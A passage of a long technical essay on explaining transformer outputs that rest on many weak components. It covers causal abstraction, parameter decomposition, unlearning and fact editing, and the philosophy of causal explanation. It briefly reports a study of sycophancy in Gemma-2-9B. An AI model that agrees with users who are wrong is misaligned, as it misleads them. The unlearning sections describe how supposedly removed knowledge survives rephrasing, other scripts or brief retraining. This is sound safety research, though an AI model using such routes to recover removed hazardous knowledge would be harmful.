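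This also makes intervention easier. An experimenter has to change a supernode's members to change the supernode, but can change $z$ by adding a multiple of $u$ to the residual stream, without changing any head.

### When an aggregate counts as a cause

An aggregate can predict an outcome well without being a cause of it. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with a hypothetical study of cholesterol in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In their simplified model, each is either low or high.

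| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Suppose doctors set everyone's total cholesterol to medium. The chance of heart disease is 10 percent if they do it by raising HDL and lowering LDL, and 80 percent if they do the opposite. The example's frequencies imply that 48 percent of the population has heart disease, so the same change in total cholesterol could be a great benefit or a serious harm. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

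Data on the aggregate alone can hide this problem. About 61 percent of people whose total cholesterol is already medium have heart disease, which matches neither of the risks that result from setting it to medium. A randomized trial would not reveal the problem either. If every patient took a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL, the trial would find a risk of 10 percent, but it would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could produce a risk of 80 percent.

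They then change the numbers so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30 percent chance of heart disease. Total cholesterol now has a determinate effect on heart disease, so treating it as a cause is harmless. But its effect on another disease in the model, which depends only on HDL, is still ambiguous. An aggregate can therefore be a legitimate cause of one outcome and not of another.

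The same requirement is central to causal abstraction, the theory of when a simplified causal model correctly describes a more detailed system. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two states of the members, and let $\tau$ be the function that calculates the aggregate. The aggregate is a legitimate cause of an outcome $Y$ if

$$\tau(x)=\tau(x')\ \Rightarrow\ Y \text{ is the same whether we set the members to } x \text{ or to } x'.$$

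Spirtes and Scheines point out that a determinate effect would usually be a coincidence, because it requires the probabilities to match exactly. It is less of a coincidence in a transformer because, when components write directly to the logits and the final scaling is fixed, the margin depends only on the sum of their contributions.

Gao and Gao ran a control that comes close to testing the condition. On prompts with six examples, replacing an example sentence with one of the opposite class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Replacing a sentence with a different one of the same class and length changed it by only 0.08 nats. Class therefore behaves as a single variable here, since it hardly matters which sentence carries it. But this control varies the sentence rather than the heads. A stricter test would produce the same value of $z$ with different sets of writers.

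Their experiment with amplified reader heads came closer to that stricter test. Amplifying three readers never made up for the loss of the other seventeen. It should have if only the total output mattered, so the total is not an adequate coarse variable over the range they tried.

### Counting votes

In the running example, the number of active supporters meets the condition exactly. If 170 of the 200 are active, support is 8.5 nats and the margin is 0.5, whichever 170 they are. The count is a legitimate cause of both the margin and the answer.

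The number of active components does not determine the margin when their contributions are unequal. In the earlier case, one component contributes 1.5 nats and 170 contribute 0.05 each, against an opposition of 8, so the margin is 2 nats when all 171 are active. Removing any 30 components reduces the count to 141, but the margin falls to 0.5 nats if all 30 are weak and to −0.95 nats if the strong one is among them.

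- If all 30 are small, support falls to 8.5 nats and the answer leads by 0.5.
- If the large component is among them, support falls to 7.05 nats and the answer trails by 0.95.

The count is the same in both cases, but the model gives different answers. An experimenter who removed 30 components at random would remove the large one about 18 percent of the time, and the answer would stay the same the other 82 percent of the time. This average would look like a noisy effect of the count, although which components were removed fully determines each result.

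The count leaves the outcome ambiguous only between 132 and 160 active components, where it depends on the large component. With 161 or more the answer always wins, and with 131 or fewer it never does. At 165, for example, the count is enough to explain why the answer wins but not the size of the margin, which is 1.7 nats with the large component and 0.25 without it.

Replacing the count with the total contribution solves the problem here, because any combination that supplies 8.5 nats gives a margin of 0.5. This would fail if the components also affected the answer through later parts of the network. In the original example of 200 equal components, suppose a later head reads only the first hundred and subtracts one nat from the margin if fewer than 80 of those are active. Removing any 30 components still leaves 8.5 nats of direct support, but the margin is 0.5 if all 30 come from the second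 hundred and −0.5 if they all come from the first. To make the effect determinate again, the researcher needs a second variable for the first hundred or a sum that includes indirect effects.

### The number of voters depends on the units

Merging components can change how diffuse an output appears. The table shows the same 10 nats of support divided into different numbers of equal units.

| Units | Contribution of each (nats) | Quota | Degree of responsibility of each |
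|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 0.025 | 321 | 1/80 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 161 | 1/40 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 33 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

When the components are grouped into five units, the answer depends on every unit, since removing any one produces a tie, even though the network and the prompt haven't changed. A statement that an answer rests on hundreds of weak components is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the units, and the choice of units needs some justification beyond convenience.

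Parameter decomposition looks for that justification in the network's weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They train the pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering on any input. The rest must be removable in any combination, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage. Weights that the network always uses together tend to end up in the same piece, even if they belong to different attention heads.

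Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In the attention layer they studied most closely, no piece of the query or key weights was confined to one head. One head in that layer was a textbook "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one, but several other heads also attended to recent tokens. They traced this attention to one query piece and one key piece that both extend across the heads, whereas someone counting heads would see several weak contributors. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and removing any other query piece did not. Removing its interaction with the key piece eliminated that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

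This is good evidence that some apparent votes among heads come from counting the wrong units, but these pieces can't account for all such votes. Each piece lies within one weight matrix, so it can join heads in the same layer but not in different layers. Gao and Gao's writer heads are spread over layers 10 to 23. Joining them would also require clustering pieces across matrices, a step that Bushnaq and colleagues developed but rarely used.

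Their pieces also seem less arbitrary than transcoder features. When they allowed between half and four times the original number of pieces, the network still used about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. One would expect a stable count if the method were finding units that the network actually has.

But a different decomposition method can find different units. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, note that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which one the model uses. Their method ties each piece to an activation feature that it reads or writes. They compared it with Bushnaq and colleagues' method on one weight matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. A judge saw four examples that activated a piece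 and one that belonged to another piece, and had to find the odd one out. Accuracy was 62 percent for Cao and colleagues' pieces and 20 percent, the same as guessing, for Bushnaq and colleagues'. Cao and colleagues ran the rival method themselves, on one matrix rather than a whole model, so this doesn't overturn the result on the smaller network. But it isn't yet safe to assume that the same units would emerge in a large model.

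An output can also appear to depend on a few units of one kind but many of another. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They gave the model Gemma-2-9B-it 948 social situations, each with a neutral instruction and with instructions to adopt three kinds of agreeable persona. They then subtracted the neutral activations from the persona activations to isolate what the persona added. For the approval-seeking persona, adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the change in behaviour.

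However, none of the 96 attention heads that Jain and colleagues tested mattered selectively for the approval-seeking persona, which relied instead on heads that all three personas shared. They conclude that a behaviour's representation can be compact while the computation that produces it is distributed. Voting-style overdetermination across many heads can therefore coexist with a short description in terms of directions.

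The eight directions could produce the behaviour, but removing them from a sycophantic run caused less than 7 percent of the disruption of zeroing the whole layer, for all three personas. Jain and colleagues attribute this small effect to redundancy. The test is weak, however, because it removed the directions at one layer and only at the last token, so later heads could still get the same information from earlier tokens. Zeroing a whole layer is also so destructive that even an important removal could seem minor by comparison.

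### Do supernodes pass the test?

One objection to supernodes is that people build them by hand. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge. They also admit to labelling mistakes, even in arithmetic. From examples alone, they labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5.

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses a language model to sort features into supernodes based on their descriptions. These groups scored as well as groups made by people on automated measures of interpretability. On two-step questions about capitals, the language model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The groups therefore do not depend on one analyst's taste, but their members may still not act as one cause, since people and language models might both group features whose descriptions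 merely sound alike.

Analysts may also fit the groups to the result they want to explain, since they choose the members after seeing the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a group, they chose the range of layers where this affected the output most. The intervention is also almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because it uses the same connections from which they calculated the edge, so only effects further along the chain are a real test.

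Those further effects mostly agreed with the graphs. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the path that computes the last digit, but left the path for the approximate size of the sum mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the last column would give 92. Suppressing a group therefore affected the right part of the calculation, but knowing the group wasn't enough to predict the exact answer.

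Supernodes also leave part of the computation unexplained. For one acronym prompt, the default pruning left a graph of 55 nodes, which scored 0.70 on a measure of how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. A graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. On a prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Error nodes make the gap visible. Larger transcoders reduce it, but they also split features more finely, which makes grouping more necessary.

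An incomplete group can still appear decisive if the intervention is strong enough. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change an output, and they suspect their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms. Suppose an analyst finds only 30 of the 200 supporters in the running example. Setting them to zero leaves the answer ahead by 0.5 nats, but reversing them, so that each contributes −0.05, puts it behind by 1 nat.

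The usual intervention multiplies every member of a supernode by the same factor, so it also cannot reveal the ambiguity in the cholesterol example. This is like testing one drug that always changes HDL and LDL in the same proportions. To find out whether the group has a determinate effect, an experimenter would have to reach the same total in several ways, such as by suppressing different members.

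In Yavuz's measurements of every subset of twelve neurons, a weighted total was a good but inexact coarse variable for those groups. The measurements were not made on supernodes.

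## Removing knowledge that is stored redundantly

Grouping many components into one variable makes an answer easier to describe, but removing a fact from a model still requires changing the components themselves. A developer might want to do this because a person has demanded the deletion of private data, or because the knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model without the relevant text would work but usually costs too much, so researchers try to remove the knowledge from the trained model.

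### How many components an edit must reach

Suppose the answer in the running example is a fact that a developer wants to delete. The edit has to change a minimal flipping set, which contains 40 of the 200 supporting components. Each additional nat of margin adds 20 components to that set.

Removing forty components is enough only for that one prompt. The other 160 still supply 8 nats, so the answer still wins on prompts where the opposition is weaker. The table is based on the assumption that the same 200 components support the answer however the question is worded.

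| Opposition on the prompt (nats) | Margin before the edit (nats) | Components the edit must remove |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 2 | 40 |
| 7 | 3 | 60 |
| 6 | 4 | 80 |
| 4 | 6 | 120 |

The edit must be large enough to overcome the answer's largest lead on any prompt, and nobody can list every prompt. It must be even larger if the model samples its answers. After 60 removals, the answer trails by 1 nat on the original prompt, but the model would still give that answer 27 percent of the time if there were only one rival.

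Bigger edits also do more damage, because components usually support more than one fact. Suppose a second fact has the same margin, and 150 of the 200 components that support the first fact also support the second. An edit of 40 components can avoid all the shared ones, but an edit of 120 has to include at least 70 of them, so the model loses the second fact too.

### Writing a new fact and removing an old one

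Early work on editing facts aimed at a single place in the network. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced rank-one model editing, or ROME, which treats a weight matrix $W$ in one MLP layer as a lookup table. The input is a key, such as the model's internal representation of "Eiffel Tower", and the output is a value that carries what the model recalls about it. ROME finds a value $v_*$ that would make the model give a new answer. It then adds a matrix $\Delta$ such that, in the notation of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024),

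$$(W+\Delta)\,k_*\approx v_*,$$

where $k_*$ is the key. The matrix $\Delta$ has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row, so it can push the layer's output in only one direction.

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using causal tracing, a form of denoising. They corrupted the prompt by adding noise to the subject's embeddings, then measured how much of the answer's probability returned when they restored each activation. On average, the effects were largest in the early to middle MLP layers.

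*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work, using 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, edits were slightly less successful on facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

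These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they repeated the analysis with other editing methods and goals. The layer explained much less of the variation in those cases, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

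Redundant storage could explain why the layer with the strongest tracing effect is not always the best one to edit, since many layers may support the same fact. One check counts against this explanation. It used only facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and methods that edit five layers at once, enough to cover all of those layers. The results were nearly identical.

The other explanation is that writing a new answer is a different task from removing an old one. In the running example, an editor could make one component add 2.1 nats to the rival answer. This would change the output while all 200 supporting components stayed active. The same edit would also work if a single component stored the fact. ROME's success at a layer is therefore weak evidence of where the old fact is stored or how many components support it.

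Hase and colleagues also tried erasure, in which the edit only has to lower the probability of the correct answer, and tracing was no more useful there. This result doesn't rule out the second explanation, because an edit can lower an answer's probability by adding something that counteracts its support, without deleting any of it. A test that measures only the output can't distinguish counteracting from deletion.

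ROME's edits are also narrow. Meng and colleagues found that editing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" does not change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so each has to be edited separately. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that edits to facts about "cheese" do not carry over to "fromage".

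### Other wordings and other languages

Most current unlearning methods, which aim to remove knowledge from a model, train the model further. They use a forget set of text the model should lose and usually a retain set of text it should keep. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. SimNPO treats the answers in the forget set as examples of bad answers. RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the text in the forget set.

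Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested these three methods on 174 combinations of language and script. They taught models invented facts, mostly about fictional authors, in one language and then trained the models to forget them in that language. They stopped once this training had closed about 95 percent of the gap in answer likelihood between the taught model and one that had never seen the facts. Then they asked the questions and scored the answers in the other languages.

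| Method | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---:|---:|
| RMU | 18% | 75% |
| SimNPO | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 71% | 26% |

The models had learned each fact in only one language, so the surviving answers did not come from separate training in the others. The effect of gradient difference spread furthest across languages, but on average it pushed the answers below the level of a model that had never seen the facts, so its better score partly reflects crude suppression of the answers.

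Changing the script was enough to defeat unlearning in one case. After training on Hindi questions in Roman letters, the likelihood of the right answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When Skow and colleagues put the same question in Hindi's own script, the likelihood fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The answer was in Hindi script both times, so the training had blocked one way of reaching the answer's words rather than simply blocking the words themselves.

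Whether unlearning works can also depend on the form of the answer. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) describes training that stops a model from producing "1947" but not from picking "A" in a multiple-choice question where A stands for 1947, because the training never suppressed the letter.

These results show that several routes lead to a fact, which is enough to make a local edit fail, but they leave open whether the routes end in separate copies of the fact or in a single copy.

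### Multi-step questions

A model might also reveal a fact by using it as a step in answering a different question. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, applied six unlearning methods to three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They compared direct questions with six kinds of multi-step question. For example, after a model had unlearned a person's country of citizenship, they asked it for the continent where the person held citizenship. Their score is the percentage of the model's original accuracy that unlearning eliminated.

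The score varied widely with the kind of question. One method, which subtracts a set of weight changes from Llama-3.1-8B, scored 59 on direct questions and 64 on simple chains of facts, but only 28 on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

However, multi-step questions did not consistently expose more of the remaining knowledge than direct questions did. Removal was less complete on the multi-step questions in 62 of the 108 comparisons that the published scores allow. In 8 of the 18 pairings of model and method, unlearning removed less than 30 percent of the accuracy on direct questions. A correct multi-step answer from one of those models is not evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model still answers most of the direct questions.

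### Brief retraining and a known location

Unlearned knowledge often returns quickly after further training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, used a method similar to SimNPO to make a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on some of the text. Fewer than ten training steps reversed the unlearning, even on passages left out of the retraining. They also cite Patil and colleagues (2023), who found that supposedly deleted information can remain accessible in a model's intermediate layers.

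An erased fact can partly return without further training on it. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment on the small model Qwen2-0.5B in which an edit raised the model's error on a fact about the Eiffel Tower from 0.05 to 8.91 nats. After two more edits to unrelated facts, the error fell to 4.85 nats. The model was still far from recalling the fact, since that error corresponds to a probability below 1 percent. However, an erasure that passes a test might fail the same test after a later update.

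Quick recovery alone is not evidence of redundant storage. Suppose unlearning adds 3 nats of opposition in the running example and leaves all 200 supporters unchanged. The answer then trails by 1 nat, and any later change that weakens the new opposition by more than 1 nat restores the answer. The same would happen if one component supplied all 10 nats of support.

To tell suppression from deletion, a researcher needs to know where the fact is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted invented personal details in known weights of models with one and seven billion parameters. They divided 1,200 fictional people into six groups, and training on text about each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then tested whether unlearning changed the weights that held the details more than other weights, on a scale where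 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

SimNPO scored 0.515 when it removed email addresses from the smaller model, the best result for an ordinary method. It suppressed the addresses well but spread its changes almost indiscriminately over the network. A simple method scored 0.915 when Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights to change. They then trained each model on other people's details and counted how many of the removed addresses it revealed. The model edited with the specified weights revealed the fewest. With phone numbers and driver's licences, though, SimNPO prevented recovery just as well, so imprecise changes do not always leave the knowledge recoverable.

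The planting also gives a rough idea of how many weights such knowledge needs. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted each group to 1 or 2 percent of the weights, neither model learned the details to a usable degree. Five percent is still tens of millions of weights in the smaller model.

### Stronger and wider edits

If a fact is supported in many places, an obvious response is to edit more of them. MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads an edit over several layers. AlphaEdit, a later method in the same family, did poorly in tests by Boglioni and colleagues. After editing, the smaller model still produced 63 percent of the tokens in the email addresses it should have forgotten, but only 59 percent of those in the details it should have kept. More aggressive settings lowered both almost equally.

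Unlearning a fact in more languages blocks more routes to it, but Skow and colleagues found that using all the languages did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in other languages. So they looked for small sets of languages from which forgetting spreads well. In models that had learned the facts in six languages, they unlearned the facts in three. The best choice of three left 14 to 31 percent less access to the facts in the remaining languages than an average choice did, but 20 to 46 percent of the original access remained.

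Training a model harder to forget something in one language can also damage its other abilities. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that lose unrelated knowledge or produce only strings of dots. The paper's explanation is that training a model to forget "When did Samuel Paty get killed?" also penalizes its use of "when" and "did", which it needs for many other questions. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), one unlearned model answered a question about how to recognize an edible mushroom by repeating the word "here".

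### Training that localizes knowledge from the start

The alternative is to prevent knowledge from spreading. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and steered what it learned from stories about trees and forests into a known region that they could later delete. The model became worse at other stories in proportion to how much text they had steered.

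Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this drawback. In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training on Wikipedia articles about biology could change only these reserved parts. They switched those parts off for a tenth of the other articles, so the model learned not to depend on them. After training, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero.

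This method required about 5 percent more computation for the same general performance and left the model with somewhat weaker knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as medicine. Relearning biology after the removal took 350 training steps, as many as for a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 50.

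The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues steered Spanish into the reserved part of a bilingual model with 64 million parameters, but left up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as it would have from 0.5 to 2 percent of that unlabelled text. Once the reserved part had begun to specialize, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed that part too. Leakage into the rest of the model shrank as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny by current standards.

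Ghosal and colleagues localized knowledge much more finely, by treating each of Wikipedia's six million articles as a separate source. Each MLP layer in their billion-parameter model contains 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. They assign each article 100 random neurons from the pool, and switching those off removes the model's knowledge of that article. Two articles share only one or two neurons per layer on average, so permanently deleting one article's neurons should have little effect on the model's knowledge of another.

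Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts that appeared only in that article, about as completely as retraining without it. Facts that appeared in several articles survived. On four standard tests of general ability, the model averaged 56.0 percent, compared with 55.5 for an ordinary model of the same size. However, developers have to define the sources before training. The method is also better at removing a source than at removing a fact. Switching off the neurons for every article that contains a fact might not remove the fact, because training tends to move repeated facts into the neurons that are always on.

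These experiments show that a model can hold some knowledge in a place small enough to delete, but in all of them the researchers arranged this during training. The evidence from ordinary models is weaker. Yavuz changed some answers by copying activations into a single neuron, and Oskin changed one prediction by removing a single attention channel, but neither result shows that the model would have lost the fact on other prompts. Boglioni and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, in which standard methods for finding the neurons behind one memorized passage largely picked the same neurons for other passages.

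## Whether such outputs have compact actual-cause explanations

To delete a fact, a developer has to change enough of the components that support it, however many there are. Explaining an answer is a different task, because an explanation must be short enough for a person to use. A sceptic could argue that no such explanation exists when an output rests on many weak components:

1. An actual-cause explanation names actual causes that together account for the output.
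2. When contributors are nearly equal, any criterion that counts one of them as a cause counts hundreds.
3. Naming only some of them is arbitrary.
4. The explanation is therefore either very long or arbitrary.

In the running example, the full list has 200 entries. Giving a shorter one means choosing among about $5\times10^{41}$ minimal sufficient sets or $2\times10^{42}$ joint causes.

### Explaining without a full list

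Everyday explanations rarely name enough causes to account for an event. Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. In his example, a car crash is caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car, each with its own causes. Nobody could state the whole history, so every explanation of the crash is partial. A speaker can name one cause, trace a chain of causes, or say only that the history includes events of a certain kind. "At least 161 of these components were active" gives this last kind of information without naming any component.

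This standard is lenient, but Lewis also lists ways an explanation can be poor. It may rule out too little, as "Some components supported the answer" does, or give the listener more than they can take in, as a table of 200 contributions does. He also denies that a good explanation has to make the causes look simple or familiar. If an answer had hundreds of miscellaneous causes, an explanation that made them look simple would be false. So Lewis's account doesn't require an explanation to list every cause, but it also doesn't guarantee that a short explanation will be informative.

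Asking why one thing happened rather than another can shorten the explanation. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that would have been just as much a reason to visit the other cities. Similarly, an explanation of why a model answered "foo" rather than "bar" can leave out every component that helped both equally. This doesn't shorten the explanation in the running example, where all 200 components favour the answer over its rival.

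### Unequal contributors

Real contributions are uneven, so a few components may contribute much more than the rest. Suppose the 200 supporters still supply 10 nats against an opposition of 8, but the strongest contributes 1.70 nats, the second strongest contributes half as much as that, the third strongest a third as much, and so on. No component can produce the answer alone and none is necessary, so this is still voting-style overdetermination. But removing the two strongest now undoes the answer, and the 62 strongest are enough to keep it. With equal contributions, it took the removal of 40 components to undo the answer and the presence of 161 to keep it.

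Someone could reasonably explain this answer by naming the two strongest components. The usual criteria would still count the others as causes, because each of the 200 belongs to some minimal flipping set. The strongest component contributes 200 times as much as the weakest, but the degree of responsibility only falls from 1/2 for the five strongest to 1/4 for the weakest. Uneven contributions give a reason to name some components first, but they don't determine how many to name.

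Measured by direct change in margin, the heads in Gao and Gao's labelling task are about as uneven as the components in the invented example. Half of the change came from 14 heads and 80 percent from 46, compared with 11 components and 62 components in the example. The removal tests suggest a flatter distribution. The largest drop from removing one head was 0.14 nats, so if the effects are additive, at least ten heads would have to be removed to undo an answer that leads by 1.3 nats.

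Cancellation can also shorten the list, as it did when Oskin measured contributions against the net total, but the short list then depends partly on what the analyst chose to cancel.

### Offering one sufficient set

An explainer could name one minimal sufficient set and admit that others would also have been enough. For example, it could truthfully say, "Components 1 to 161 were active, and together they were enough." Similarly, Lewis says that people who blame a crash on the tyre, the driver's drunkenness or his upbringing agree about the causal history and differ only over which part matters most for their purpose, such as the part that is easiest to remedy.

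When the components are equal, no purpose gives a reason to choose one set over another. The choice is then arbitrary but harmless, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the other 39 components did nothing. The explanation is still a list of 161 entries, so this reply addresses the arbitrariness but not the length.

### "Enough of them were active"

Halpern points out that a causal model can identify only causes for which it has variables. A model with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused someone's lung cancer. The sceptic assumes that each cause has to be one of the 200 components, but if we add a variable for the number of active supporters, "at least 161 supporters were active" becomes a candidate cause, and it takes only a few words to state.

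This cause may also be better than a more detailed one. In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that causes should be proportional to their effects, with neither more nor less detail than the effect requires. *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets and pecks at a scarlet one. "The target was red" is a better explanation than "the target was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red.

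Yablo makes this precise in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. One candidate *screens off* another if the effect would still have occurred with the first but without the second. A cause must screen off any more detailed candidate that includes it, and no less detailed part of it may screen it off. "At least 161 were active" screens off "all 200 were active", because 170 would also have produced the answer. The less detailed "at least 100 were active" does not screen off "at least 161 were active", because 100 to 160 would not have produced the answer.

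List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, use a simpler test. Across relevantly similar situations, the effect must occur whenever the cause is present and never when it is absent. Suppose a drug cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. The cause is "at least 150 mg". "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 would also have worked, and "more than 50 mg" isn't specific enough, because 100 would not. The same test applies to the running example:

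| Candidate cause | Answer wins whenever it holds | Answer loses its lead whenever it fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 active | yes | no |
| Components 1 to 161 active | yes | no |
| At least 100 active | no | yes |
| At least 161 active | yes | yes |

The surplus support that hides individual components from ablation also strengthens the case for citing the coarse cause rather than the exact pattern of activity. If exactly 161 components had been active, removing any one would have changed the answer, so the exact pattern would have passed the test as well as the threshold did, considering only removals. With 200 active, the answer survives small changes to the pattern, so only the threshold passes. List and Menzies call such a cause "realization-insensitive", and prove that a higher-level cause excludes the lower-level state behind it if and only if the higher-level cause has this property.

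The test depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that List and Menzies's departure from Lewis's account of counterfactuals adds an unexplained free parameter. An experimenter studying a network must make a similar choice. In the earlier case, one head feeds all 200 components. If the only alternative we consider is removing that head, the exact pattern and the answer disappear together, so the exact pattern passes the test too.

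List and Menzies also imply that no single component caused the answer, since the answer would be the same without it. This contradicts the NESS test, but one can reject the implication and still use the coarse cause because it explains more. In a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, James Woodward describes proportionality as how fully a causal claim represents the dependencies relevant to an effect. By that standard, the formula $m=0.05k-8$, where $k$ is the number of active supporters and $m$ the margin, is better than the coarse cause. It fits on one line and gives the size of the lead as well as the winner.

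A sceptic might say that later events screen off the coarse cause too. For example, once the final vector exists, nothing earlier in the network makes a further difference. Yablo calls the demand that a cause beat every rival "superproportionality" and argues that almost nothing could meet it. If each comparison is a coin toss, five rival candidates have a 98 percent chance of all eliminating one another. His own principle compares a cause only with its parts and with whatever it is part of.

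### Does the total do any causal work?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion principle is a more serious objection. As List and Menzies state it, if one property is causally sufficient for an effect, then no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. (A property supervenes on another if it cannot change unless the other does.) The exact activations of the 200 components are sufficient for the answer, and the number of active components supervenes on them, so the principle implies that the number does not cause the answer.

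List and Menzies reply that being sufficient for an effect is different from causing it. Taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for a man not to get pregnant, but it makes no difference. They apply this to recordings from monkeys' brains, which Richard Andersen's group used to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The predictions used average firing rates and were 67.5 percent accurate. Many patterns of firing across individual neurons have the same average, and List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention caused the movement and the particular pattern did not. Successful prediction doesn't establish that, but in a neural network an experimenter can produce the same total with different components and check whether the answer changes.

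Kim responds that he means causation as *production*, in which a cause brings about its effect. List and Menzies answer that nobody has made this notion clear. Their answer is less convincing for a transformer than for a brain, because each component writes a vector and the network adds the vectors up, which is a fairly clear case of production. The number of active components doesn't write a vector, so on this understanding of causation the sceptic is right that the answer had 200 causes.

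Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's idea of *program explanation* allows a short explanation despite this. Suppose a sealed flask of water cracks when the water boils. Some particular molecule broke the glass, but the temperature ensured that one molecule or another would. In their terms, the temperature "programmed for" the cracking without itself breaking the glass. Likewise, the fact that at least 161 components were active ensures that some sufficient set was at work. Unlike a list of the active components, it also shows that the answer would have been the same if a different set of at least 161 had been active.

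### Is "at least 161" an event?

"At least 161 of 200" covers an enormous number of possible patterns, and Lewis doubts that such either-or conditions can be causes. If someone strikes a match in the evening and it lights, he does not count its being "struck in the evening or twirled in the morning" as an additional cause. Similarly, Walt might be immune to smallpox because he has antibodies, and Milt because he has dormant antibody-makers. Each has something that protects him, but Lewis does not count "having something or other that protects him" as a further event.

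This objection is to positing an extra event, which the coarse explanation doesn't need to do. Lewis allows several causes to be lumped together as one big cause, so the joint activity of the 200 components can be a single event. The answer depends on that event, since it would have lost if none of the components had been active. "At least 161 were active" is then a true description of part of the causal history, and Lewis accepts such descriptions as explanations.

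The patterns also have more in common than striking and twirling do. Yablo borrows the philosopher W.V.O. Quine's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. The brain states that would count as wanting this are too varied for any manageable anatomical description to cover, but "wanting to get onto the roof" covers them all.

However, such a description has to do more than restate the effect. Saying that the answer won because of "the components with enough support to make the answer win" is close to saying that it won because it won. Lewis defends even a doctor's explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", since this rules out the possibility that the merchants secretly gave the patient a different drug. By the same reasoning, "enough components supported it" rules out a single decisive component. To learn much more, we need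 to know why those components were active.

### The size of a cause and the length of its description

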